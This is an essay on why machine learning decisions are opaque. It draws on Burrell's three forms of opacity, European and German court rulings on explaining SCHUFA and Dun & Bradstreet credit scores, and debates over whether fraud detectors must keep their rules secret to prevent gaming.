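# Why machine learning decisions are hard to understand: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the difference between machine and human reasoning

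## What a machine-made decision is and what it means not to understand it

Lenders, card companies, insurers and police forces use machine learning to sort people and their transactions into categories, such as likely or unlikely to repay, genuine or fraudulent, and worth watching or not. In machine learning, a computer derives the sorting rule from past cases, whereas older programs follow rules written by a person. The people affected often cannot find out the reasons for a decision, and often neither can the staff who deliver it. Researchers call this opacity. The word covers several problems: a bank may keep its formula secret, a customer might not understand the formula even if the bank published it, and the formula may be so unlike human reasoning that even its engineers struggle to explain its results.

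### From past loans to a refusal

A small loan model can serve as an example, with invented numbers throughout. A lender has records of 10,000 old loans, which show whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. It takes three facts from each record: the borrower's yearly income, the number of payments missed on other debts in the previous two years, and the number of years at the current address. These inputs are called features. People choose them, and someone at this lender decided to include years at the current address but leave out occupation.

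Training is the procedure that works out how much each feature should count. The computer starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, one for each feature. It uses them to predict the outcome of all 10,000 old loans, compares the predictions with what happened, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions less wrong. It repeats this until further shifts stop helping. Suppose it ends up here:

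total = −0.6 + 0.7 × (missed payments) − 0.04 × (income in thousands) − 0.1 × (years at address)

Training also sets the constant, −0.6. A standard formula, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the estimated probability of default. This whole trained calculation is the model.

An applicant earns 30,000, has missed two payments and moved house a year ago. Her total is −0.6 + 1.4 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.25, so it refuses her. In this example, managers set that cut-off, called the threshold, by weighing lost customers against bad debts; it isn't learned in training. The model and the threshold together make a classifier, which puts each case into a category, in this case "lend" or "refuse". The applicant would have got the loan if she had missed one payment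 instead of two, which would have lowered her score to 0.23, or if she had missed both but earned 46,000, which would have lowered it to 0.24.

Nobody at the lender decided that a missed payment should cancel out 17,500 of income. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) traces the difficulty to the fact that developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but typically not the final values of the weights. This lack of control also makes the method useful, because training can pick up patterns that no one would have thought to look for. The lack of control hardly matters with three features, because anyone with a calculator can follow the sum, but it matters much more when a model has thousands of weights, many of which act on intermediate values produced by other weights.

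### Two definitions of opacity, and a complaint about both

A system is opaque to a person when that person does not know, or cannot grasp, how or why it reached its output. This working definition is based on a more exact one from the philosophy of science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) argues that simulation raises new philosophical problems because it pushes humans away from the centre of the search for knowledge. It defines a process as opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

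An epistemically relevant element is, roughly, a step that bears on whether one should believe the result. Humphreys left open which steps those are, writing that it depends on the kind of process and that even in a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to keep. He also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X, given the kind of being X is, could never know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Most large simulations are essentially opaque to all humans, because no person or group could in practice redo the computations.

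This definition relies heavily on the words "know" and "relevant" but doesn't explain them much. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) set out to replace them. They treat a computation as an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, so the relevant elements are the steps that justify the result. A person can fail to know these steps in two ways. She may lack access to them, perhaps because the machine generates and discards them faster than she can follow. Or she may have access to every step but be unable to survey them, meaning check them all in the time she has. How much she must check depends on what she already knows. For example, someone who understands a standard circuit may accept its output without checking its inner workings.

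Their revised definition makes a process opaque to X at t when X "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification". The "and" is misleading, because the argument leading up to it treats either failure as enough. On a strict reading, a process would stop being opaque to someone once she had a printout of it, even if she could never finish checking it. If either failure is enough, the distinction applies well to decisions about people. An applicant who never sees the three weights lacks access, while one who receives a file with a hundred thousand weights has access but cannot survey them.

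In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that both definitions are too narrow. His counterexample is Susan, a super-scientist who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked every step. The simulation is not opaque to her under either definition. Yet she may not understand its outcome, because she may not see which earlier values made a later one high, or know what would have followed if one of them had been different. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

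In the loan example, this kind of understanding lets someone say that one fewer missed payment would have lowered the score to 0.23. A refused applicant probably has more use for that information than for confirmation that the lender calculated the score correctly, which is a reason to keep "cannot grasp" in the definition alongside "does not know". Beisbart measures difficulty for humans in general, on the ground that philosophers of simulation do not care how individuals relate to a particular program. That works for a climate model, which is about equally hard for everyone to understand, but it works poorly for a loan decision, because the bank's engineer and its customer differ greatly in how well they can understand it.

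### Opaque to whom?

Zednik concludes from Humphreys's definition that a system is opaque only in relation to somebody. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort the people around a machine learning system by role, using a loan application as one example. Zednik uses the same example and adds what each party has to know.

The applicant knows her income, her debts and the lender's decision, but usually not which facts about her went into the model or how much they counted. She may want to know what to change to score better next time, or she may want grounds for challenging the refusal. Wanting a better score can put her at odds with the lender, who may worry about gaming, which is when applicants change their data or behaviour to improve their score without becoming more likely to repay.

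The loan officer at the counter needs very little knowledge to type in the data and read off the result. In Zednik's example, the officer must know to enter the date of birth with the year first and which output to pass on to the back office, where somebody has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. Tomsett and colleagues place the real decision with the senior employees who set the rule that the counter staff apply. So the person the applicant can talk to may be unable to explain the decision. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, describes this situation, in which the officials who deal with a customer do not know how the system came to flag the customer as a credit risk. In some countries, including Ireland, the customer can obtain a detailed credit report, but it does not show how the final score came about.

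A regulator wants to know whether the lender obeys the law, so it needs to see what the model does across many applicants. In Zednik's example, a system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. A regulator cannot penalise this without discovering it, however well it understands any single refusal.

The developer knows the most about the system and can print out every weight, but she needs more than this. To change how the system behaves, which is her job, she has to know which weights, or which patterns spread across many weights, produce the behaviour in question. Zednik notes that developers typically have all the values and are often the first to call for further explanation.

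A person's role is only a rough guide to the explanation they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for failing to separate what people know from what they need. For example, an auditor might want the same fine detail as a developer without having the developer's training. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, a study of industry practitioners, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found that even inside a company the meaning of "interpretable" varied with a person's role, and that colleagues worked it out among themselves as a project went on. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish an explanation, the information a system provides, from an interpretation, the understanding somebody gains from it. A lender can send out explanations that give nobody any understanding, so its claim to have a transparent model means little unless it also says who the model is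 transparent to and for what purpose.

### What happened, why, and whether it was justified

The same person can also ask for different things. If the refused applicant asks what the system did, the answer is a description of how it went from an income of 30,000, two missed payments and one year at the address to 0.38, which is above 0.25. For Zednik, who borrows his scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, a full answer would be the function that maps every combination of inputs to its output.

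If she asks why the system did it, the answer has to refer to the world outside the machine. Missed payments raise the score because, among the 10,000 old loans, borrowers who had missed payments defaulted more often. Zednik illustrates the difference between "what" and "why" with an old story, which he calls probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The network sorted the pictures correctly, but it was relying on the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one. Someone who checked only how it sorted the pictures would have found nothing wrong.

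Finally, she may be asking whether the refusal was justified. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people who ask "why?" after a rejected credit card application want reasons that could justify the rejection, not only a causal account of how it came about. A correlation can be real and still be a bad reason for a refusal. If past borrowers born abroad had defaulted more often, a lender that counted place of birth could explain its scores but might well be breaking the law. In the invented model, years at the current address count against everybody who has just moved, and the arithmetic doesn't settle whether that is fair. Müller asks for a degree of justification rather than complete transparency, which humans could not offer either. He notes that we ask for much more justification when the stakes are high.

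Müller also credits Durán and Formanek with focusing the definition of opacity on justification. This seems to confuse justifying belief in a result with justifying the decision itself. Their justification is a chain of steps that supports belief in a result, and Beisbart requires that the result follow from the starting conditions and the assumptions of the model. A regulator could check every step of the loan calculation, find no mistake, and still conclude that the lender was not justified in refusing the loan.

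The three questions do not divide neatly among the parties, though Zednik comes close to saying they do. He argues that applicants should care about the "why" and can leave the "what" to the bank's staff, because the personal data belong to the applicant while the structures and processes that handle them belong to the bank. But one of his own examples of an error is a date of birth in the wrong format that raises the risk value. The applicant has more reason than anyone to catch this error, and an answer to the "why", such as that young borrowers default more often, would not help her do so.

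### Burrell's three forms

None of these definitions explains why a person doesn't understand a decision. The sociologist Jenna Burrell took up that question in her 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*. The paper covers systems that classify and rank with consequences for people, including spam filters, credit card fraud detection, search engines, insurance and loan qualification, and credit scoring. Burrell observed that someone who receives a decision from such a system rarely has any concrete sense of how or why the inputs led to it.

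Burrell gave three reasons why machine learning decisions are hard to understand, and treated each as a form of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state body could disclose how its system works but chooses not to. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the person lacks the training in code or statistics to use it. The third is a mismatch between the model's calculation and the concepts and steps of human reasoning, which makes the calculation hard for even experts to interpret. Burrell demonstrated this mismatch with models that recognise handwritten digits and filter spam. Other writers, including Müller, have since classified opacity differently.

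Burrell separated the forms of opacity because she held that each needs its own remedy. Remedies for secrecy include requiring disclosure and letting an independent auditor examine the system. Technical illiteracy calls for teaching, or for people who can explain the system to non-specialists. For the mismatch between machine and human reasoning, the options she considered include using a simpler model, testing the system's results without following its calculation, and keeping machine learning out of some decisions.

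## Trade secrets and the right to know how a credit score was made

Secrecy looks like the easiest of Burrell's forms of opacity to remedy, because somebody already has the missing information and could disclose it. Credit bureaus, which collect payment records and sell scores to lenders, have often refused to do so, arguing that their method is a trade secret. European courts have been deciding how far that defence extends, and much of the litigation involves the German bureau SCHUFA. According to Jäger's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026), SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, and about 11,000 companies can access the data.

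### What counts as a trade secret

Under EU Directive 2016/943, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), information is a trade secret only if it meets three conditions. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have easy access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so marking a document "confidential" is not enough. A secret can consist of familiar parts, since the test also covers their "precise configuration and assembly". For example, every lender knows that missed payments matter, but the exact amount by which a missed payment lowers a score may still be secret.

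The trade secret test suits some of the things a credit bureau can withhold much better than others. The existence of a score is a poor candidate, because the bureau sells scores to thousands of companies and the person scored may be the only party who doesn't know about it. Among the inputs, a person's own payment record can hardly be a secret from her, but the bureau's choice of which facts to include might qualify if it took long testing to work out.

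The weights are the best candidate for trade secret protection, because anyone who learned the three weights and the constant in the invented loan example could reproduce every score the lender calculates.

It is harder to say whether error rates are trade secrets. A bureau might know how often people with a given score default, or estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. (It can only estimate the second figure, because those applicants never received the loans.) A rival could not build the model from these figures. But a bureau with a poor record profits from hiding it, so the figures may be valuable because they are secret, though not in the same way as a recipe.

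### The commercial case and Pasquale's reply

The commercial argument for secrecy starts from the cost of building a good score. A bureau has to gather records, clean them, try out features and test the result against later defaults. Much of the expense lies in the records, which a bureau doesn't give away when it discloses its weights. SCHUFA gets its records from the companies that belong to its system. A newcomer with SCHUFA's weights but no payment histories couldn't score anybody.

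Disclosure could help an established competitor with similar records copy the formula without going through the same trial and error. How much it would help depends on what the bureau discloses and to whom. Telling one applicant how her missed payments counted reveals far less than publishing the whole formula, although a rival could try to piece the formula together from many such answers. Showing the formula to a judge who must keep it confidential reveals nothing to competitors.

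The next step in the argument is that if rivals can copy a model, fewer firms will pay to develop better ones, and lenders and borrowers will end up with worse models. This is an empirical guess. Lenders lose money on bad debts whether or not anyone can copy their model, so they have a reason to pay for accuracy anyway. Even if investment did fall somewhat, that loss would have to be weighed against the interests of people who cannot challenge a refusal of credit. The argument seems to justify some protection for a model's weights against competitors, but it gives little support for refusing to explain anything to the person scored. Firms also argue that secrecy prevents people from gaming the model, which is a stronger argument in fraud detection.

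The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), argues that secrecy also helps firms avoid scrutiny. When a firm hides its method from competitors, it also hides it from regulators and journalists, who then cannot establish whether the firm discriminates or breaks other rules. Pasquale calls this opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". The term covers locked files, confidentiality agreements and obfuscation, in which a firm complies with a request for information by delivering so much material that the investigator can't find what matters.

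Pasquale's concept is narrower than Burrell's because it covers only "remediable" opacity, which people maintain and could end. Burrell's also covers calculations that experts struggle to interpret even with full access. Pasquale's argument doesn't show that any particular firm has something to hide, and a bureau may sincerely fear being copied. But an outsider can't tell an honest bureau from a dishonest one while both withhold the same information. Zednik's regulator, looking for a hidden penalty on foreign birthplaces, is in this position.

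SCHUFA may also have a reason for secrecy unrelated to its rivals: it sells people information about their own credit standing, so it has some interest in limiting what they can learn for free. BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* reports that 700,000 people had subscriptions from SCHUFA and its subsidiary Forteil at the end of that year, for services that include a daily updated credit score.

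### The European SCHUFA judgment of December 2023

The European cases depend on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. It allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract or when a national law authorises it with safeguards. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

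Bureaus answered such demands by saying that they didn't decide anything. In case C-634/21, a lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which items it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

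The Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. This rejected the claim that only the bureau's customers decide. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the applicant could not get an explanation from the bureau, which would say that it had decided nothing, or from the lender, which generally wouldn't know how the bureau had arrived at the score. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, people in this position can therefore ask for human review, state their view and contest the decision.

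Under the judgment, applicants had to show that the bank had relied heavily on the score, which was hard to do without seeing the bank's internal files. Some German courts were strict about this. In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) announced in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that it intended to dismiss a claimant's appeal. It accepted the European rule but held that a mere possibility that the score had influenced someone was not enough.

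### A ten-euro phone contract

The next European case was about what a credit bureau must say when it owes an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain. The bureau went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

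The bureau had told her very little. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down for poor credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least to justify withholding it. The bureau still gave her no more information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so because it thought the bureau had disclosed enough.

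CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the bureau would have to disclose. His list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court then referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

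On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation. The bureau must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and intelligibly, however complex the calculation. She must be able to understand which of her data the bureau used and how they led to the result, because otherwise she cannot sensibly contest it. Since the bureau's letter contradicted the actual assessment, the bureau would also have to explain the difference.

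The court also held that merely sending a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. In Burrell's terms, a formula would end the secrecy, but technical illiteracy would still prevent most recipients from understanding it. The court suggested, as one possible explanation, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

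This suits an applicant who wants to understand, but it may disappoint one who suspects the explanation is false, as CK had reason to. The expert's list would have let her recalculate the score and compare it with others. The court pointed out that she could check her personal data under a separate part of Article 15, but accurate data don't prove that the bureau used them as it claims. She would probably need an authority or a judge to check whether the explanation is true.

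The court ruled that a credit bureau that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the competent authority or court. That body, rather than the bureau, then weighs the bureau's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. Staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so showing them a formula does not make it public. An Austrian provision had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

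### Four German rulings in October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, Germany's highest civil court, applied these principles to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at their scores. It replied in 2023 with their stored data and a table of the scores it had passed to companies over the previous twelve months. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), citing the written judgments, reports that each entry in the table had a date, a score, a rating level, a probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data. The types included past defaults, recent credit activity and length of credit history. How much each type affected the scores was in dispute.

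In October 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden had largely sided with the claimants. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the most important criteria and which data it had used for the "base score", a general figure it calculates for consumers. SCHUFA appealed in all four cases. The federal court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing and decision.

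SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had ordered the explanation without establishing whether any company had relied heavily on a score in a decision that significantly affected a claimant. Under the European judgment of 2023, the right to an explanation depends on such reliance. The Dresden court must now examine this for each score. The claimants also have to rewrite two of their requests, which the federal court found too vague.

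The federal court made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* explains that a claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a decision against her, such as a refused loan or tenancy, followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. She can find the recipient and date in the copy of her data that SCHUFA must provide, so she doesn't need the bank's files. According to Rijo, the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

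SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, an article on a German advice site, points out. It might show, for instance, that the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low. Banks often check income and spending themselves. But SCHUFA now has to obtain that evidence, and it can get it more easily than the applicant can because the bank is its customer.

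The judges also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The 2023 letters would not be enough. SCHUFA still won the appeals, which is why it could welcome rulings that some headlines reported as a defeat.

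Nobody has yet established that these four claimants have a right to the explanation, and *SCHUFA-Urteil*, a report on the website ifun.de, notes that the Dresden court will also have to decide how detailed an explanation must be. The federal judges doubted whether the right covers the base score, since SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves. If no lender receives the score, a lender could hardly have relied on it. A person might then have a right to an explanation of the score her bank saw, but not of the one SCHUFA showed her.

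At the hearing in June, the claimants' lawyer Axel Rinkler had argued for a broader right. He said an explanation has a "preventive" function because it lets people correct errors before a bank refuses them a loan, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score*. Hubrig (2026) objects similarly to the rulings in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. She praises them for making proof easier but complains that people who simply want to know what SCHUFA calculates must first be refused.

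The objection is strong when it comes to the weights. People can already obtain their stored data without having suffered any harm, and can spot a loan they never took out or a debt they have since paid, but not a mistake in how the bureau turns correct data into a score. The wording of Article 15 also gives the critics some support, because it requires information about the logic "at least" in cases of automated decisions, which doesn't obviously rule it out in other cases.

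### SCHUFA's old and new scores

By the time of the rulings, SCHUFA had begun to replace the scores at issue. The old system used more than 250 criteria, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). People who asked for an explanation learned broadly how it worked, for instance that it used "logistic regression", but not which details about them counted or how much. One example in the slides has a base score of 99.62 per cent and separate scores of 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for mail order. Someone who received these numbers could not tell from them why the scores differed.

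The invented loan model also uses logistic regression. With 250 criteria, the sum would be tedious to follow, but a specialist who had the weights could still tell which criteria had lowered a score. If the description is accurate, the old score was hard to understand mainly because SCHUFA kept the weights secret. This is opacity in Pasquale's sense, and SCHUFA has since shown that it could remedy much of it.

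On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score with twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999 points. It calls this the first completely transparent credit score in the world, and says that people and companies now see the same number. SCHUFA has published how it awards points, and Jäger reproduces the ranges. The last column below shows the points for an invented woman who has lived at the same address for 25 years. Her bank account and credit card are old enough to earn full points, her bank has verified her identity, and she has no defaults, no loans and no credit enquiries in the past year.

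| Criterion | Possible points | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 94 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0–117 | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | 99 |
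| New instalment loans, past year | 0–66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 |
| Credit status (how past instalment loans ended) | 0–19 | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | **934** |

She loses 55 points for having no mortgage and 10 for never having repaid an instalment loan. If she now moves house and nothing else changes, her score drops by 94 points to 840, because anyone who has been at an address for seven months or less gets the minimum for that criterion. If she had stayed put but had a default that she settled two years ago, she would get 152 points instead of 264 for payment defaults, a loss of 112. Moving after 20 years or more therefore lowers the score nearly as much as a default settled two years ago. Anyone with an unsettled default gets no score, and the company that enquires learns that a default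 exists.

The Court of Justice suggested this sort of explanation, and people can work it out without asking SCHUFA. SCHUFA's choice to publish its points also weakens the prediction that disclosure must destroy a score's value. But the prediction has only been tested for a short time, and SCHUFA chose to publish under considerable legal pressure. It also published the points for a newly designed score and did not disclose the weights of the old one.

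The old score is also still in use. According to Jäger, only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers were to use the new one at first, rising to half by the end of 2026, and banks would not adopt it until 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticised the transition because people can't tell which score a company is using. An applicant might add up her 934 points while her bank uses a different score. Even after the bank switches, the table won't show the bank's cut-off or how often people with 934 points default.

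Complaints collected by vzbv between March and May 2026 suggest that people are still confused even though the points are now published. One man with more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others found that their rating had fallen when the system changed, although their finances had not worsened, and got only general replies when they asked why. Advisers picked out cases that stood out, and vzbv warns that these don't show how common such experiences are.

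Some complaints are about the rules themselves. One person in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" This person evidently knew that the address counted and wanted a justification. A 22-year-old objected that the score penalised him for the short contracts and tenancies normal at his age. SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion and that two thirds of people between 18 and 25 have a good or excellent score. Both may be right, because a score can leave out age and still reward 20 years as a bank customer, which no 22-year-old can have. When the points are public, people can at least argue about specific rules.

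### The new German law

Germany has also passed a law on credit scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act. It was due to take effect on 20 November 2026, a date Hubrig still gave two days beforehand. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the law obliges SCHUFA to explain its calculation methods transparently, whether or not a person has been refused a loan or tenancy. That would give people much of the preventive right that the claimants failed to obtain in Karlsruhe, where the judges had to apply the law as it stood in October.

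How people will enforce it is less clear. The vzbv describes section 37a as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring in Germany, with more specific requirements on transparency and on the data a bureau may use. But it says individuals will still have to assert their rights under the GDPR. A bureau might then argue that the condition from the October rulings still applies in court. Reuters leaves open whether the new law will lead to further litigation.

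The digital trade association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty after the European SCHUFA judgment but criticised a draft from early 2026 that banned the use of address data without exception. Under such a ban, someone would have to decide whether address data includes how long a person has lived at an address, which is worth up to 94 points in SCHUFA's new score.

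## Secrecy to prevent evasion in fraud detection

SCHUFA can publish how it awards points partly because much of what it counts is hard to change, such as how long a person has lived at one address. Fraud departments have a harder problem because some of the people they assess are trying to look like everyone else and will use anything they learn about the system to do so. Their main argument for secrecy is therefore that it keeps this information from offenders, whereas the trade secret argument is about keeping it from competitors.

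A Dutch ministry made a typical argument for secrecy when a campaign called Bij Voorbaat Verdacht ("suspected from the outset") asked which criteria the government's SyRI system used to pick out possible welfare fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* reports that the ministry refused to say which data and connections it looked for, because potential lawbreakers "would know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate".

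The ministry's answer combines three claims: offenders will adapt, they will learn from disclosure what to change, and the system will then catch fewer of them. Each claim is plausible but can be false for a particular system.

### Features that are cheap to fake

Offenders can adapt only if they can change what the system measures. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg trace gaming to the use of proxies in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019). Proxies are observable facts that stand in for something the operator can't observe. Nobody can see an applicant's future work, for instance, so a software company might screen applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. If the company discloses this, anyone can buy a subscription, and the criterion stops being useful. If it instead uses grades in software engineering courses, which the university can confirm, applicants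 have to learn the material to get better grades, so disclosure might even improve the pool of applicants.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change the facts about himself before it classifies him, but each change lowers his utility. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he will turn a rejection into an acceptance if the changes needed lower his utility by less than 2. Jury wants the classifier to judge Contestant correctly as he was before any changes.

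In their example, a school has noticed that children from homes with more books do better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the children who do well are exactly those from homes with at least 100 books, and that a book costs 0.05. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, a family with 61 books will buy 39 more for 1.95 and get in. A family with 60 would have to pay 2, which is all that admission is worth to it, so it doesn't buy them. The school wrongly admits the children of every family that started with 61 to 99 books.

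Instead of keeping its cut-off secret, the school could publish a cut-off of 139. A family with 100 books would then buy 39 and get in, while a family with 99 would need 40 and stay out. The school would classify every family correctly under a public rule, but families who started with 100 to 138 books would have to buy books they don't need. An honest benefit claimant might similarly have to produce extra documents because other people forge the usual ones.

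If a book cost 3, nobody would buy any, and the school could safely publish the original cut-off of 100. If books were free, every family could have as many as it liked, so the count would be useless once the school disclosed that it used it. The gaming argument is therefore strongest for features that people can change at almost no expense.

The higher cut-off works only if the school knows the price and every family finds it equally hard to pay. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn good rules when the difficulty of gaming them has a simple structure, as it does with books. Without such a structure, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that some changes would hurt a spammer more than others,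 since removing a harmful link, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their assumptions about these losses were somewhat wrong. But the test used a model of how spammers would respond, so it doesn't show how real spammers would react to a published rule.

The game also leaves out the possibility that people improve. Since Jury's success depends on Contestant's original facts, a pupil who responded to the rule by studying would still count as unqualified. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish this kind of response from gaming. If someone learns that paying debts on time raises a credit score and starts paying on time, their score rises and they probably become more likely to repay. A claimant who learns that the authorities compare her declared savings with tax records may decide to declare all her savings. The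 system would then flag her less often because she had stopped breaking the rules.

### What offenders can learn without disclosure

The second claim, that disclosure tells offenders what to change, is true only if they don't already know. Some features are too obvious to hide. A card thief will guess that the bank looks at the amount of a payment, and Cofone and Strandburg quote fraud researchers who assume this. Hardt and colleagues add that information can leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, so they call secrecy "not a robust solution", though they accept that some systems may need secrecy.

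Repeat offenders have the most opportunity to infer a bank's rules for detecting card fraud, because they can attempt many payments and compare which ones the bank approves or refuses. A customer whose card the bank blocks once, while she is on holiday, learns almost nothing. Secrecy may therefore keep the rules from her more effectively than from a professional thief, although she is the one who needs an explanation. Secrecy still has some value for the bank, because failed attempts use up the thief's time and stolen cards, and the bank can change its rules before he has worked them out.

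How much disclosure helps an offender also depends on what the operator discloses. Cofone and Strandburg argue that an operator can usually disclose where its data come from and what outcome the model predicts, because the person assessed can't change either. A list of features reveals more, but without the weights nobody can tell from it which changes would be enough. They also argue that complex models are especially hard to game, because a better score may require coordinated changes to many features.

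This last argument applies to a person working by hand from a list of features. It is much weaker against someone who has the model file, because a computer can run the model thousands of times and search for inputs that pass. The authors accept that the gaming threat is sometimes real. They note that a single algorithm can replace many human decision-makers, so one successful trick can work everywhere, and that a model can't detect when people start to behave oddly. Their article is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how much gaming followed disclosure in any system. It gives good reasons to reject gaming as a blanket excuse for secrecy, but an operator could still be right that disclosing a particular feature would let people game the system.

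The operator may also have reasons to exaggerate the threat of gaming. A system built on weak proxies is easier to game and more embarrassing to publish. Cofone and Strandburg point out that its operator can either hide the proxies or look for better ones, and that the threat gives it a convenient excuse for hiding them.

### SpamAssassin's public rules

A detection system can keep working even when its methods are public. The email filter SpamAssassin, first released in 2001, still works although it is open source and anyone can download its code and rules. It runs many tests on each message, adds or subtracts points for each result, and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. A sender can run the same software on a message before sending it.

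The filter has remained useful partly because publishing the code doesn't disclose everything that affects a decision. Each administrator can change the points and the threshold, and the filter can learn from the mail an organisation receives, so two installations may classify the same message differently. Some of its tests check shared lists of computers known to send spam, and a sender can't get off such a list by rewording a message. The maintainers can also publish new rules when senders adapt to the old ones.

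The spam filter SpamAssassin works even though its rules are public, so a detector doesn't have to keep its method secret to work at all. Publishing the rules may still make it less effective, since senders do adjust their messages to get past filters. Measuring that loss would require comparing SpamAssassin with an identical filter whose rules were secret. Mistakes also matter less in spam filtering than in card fraud detection, because a missed spam message is usually a nuisance, while a missed fraud costs somebody money.

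An operator can also publish its method and leave part of the outcome to chance. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), research funded by the NatWest banking group, suggests that such systems could resist gaming without losing accuracy. Random selection is easier to defend for tax audits than for loans, since a refused loan applicant could fairly complain that an identical applicant was accepted.

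### Card payments with the meaning removed

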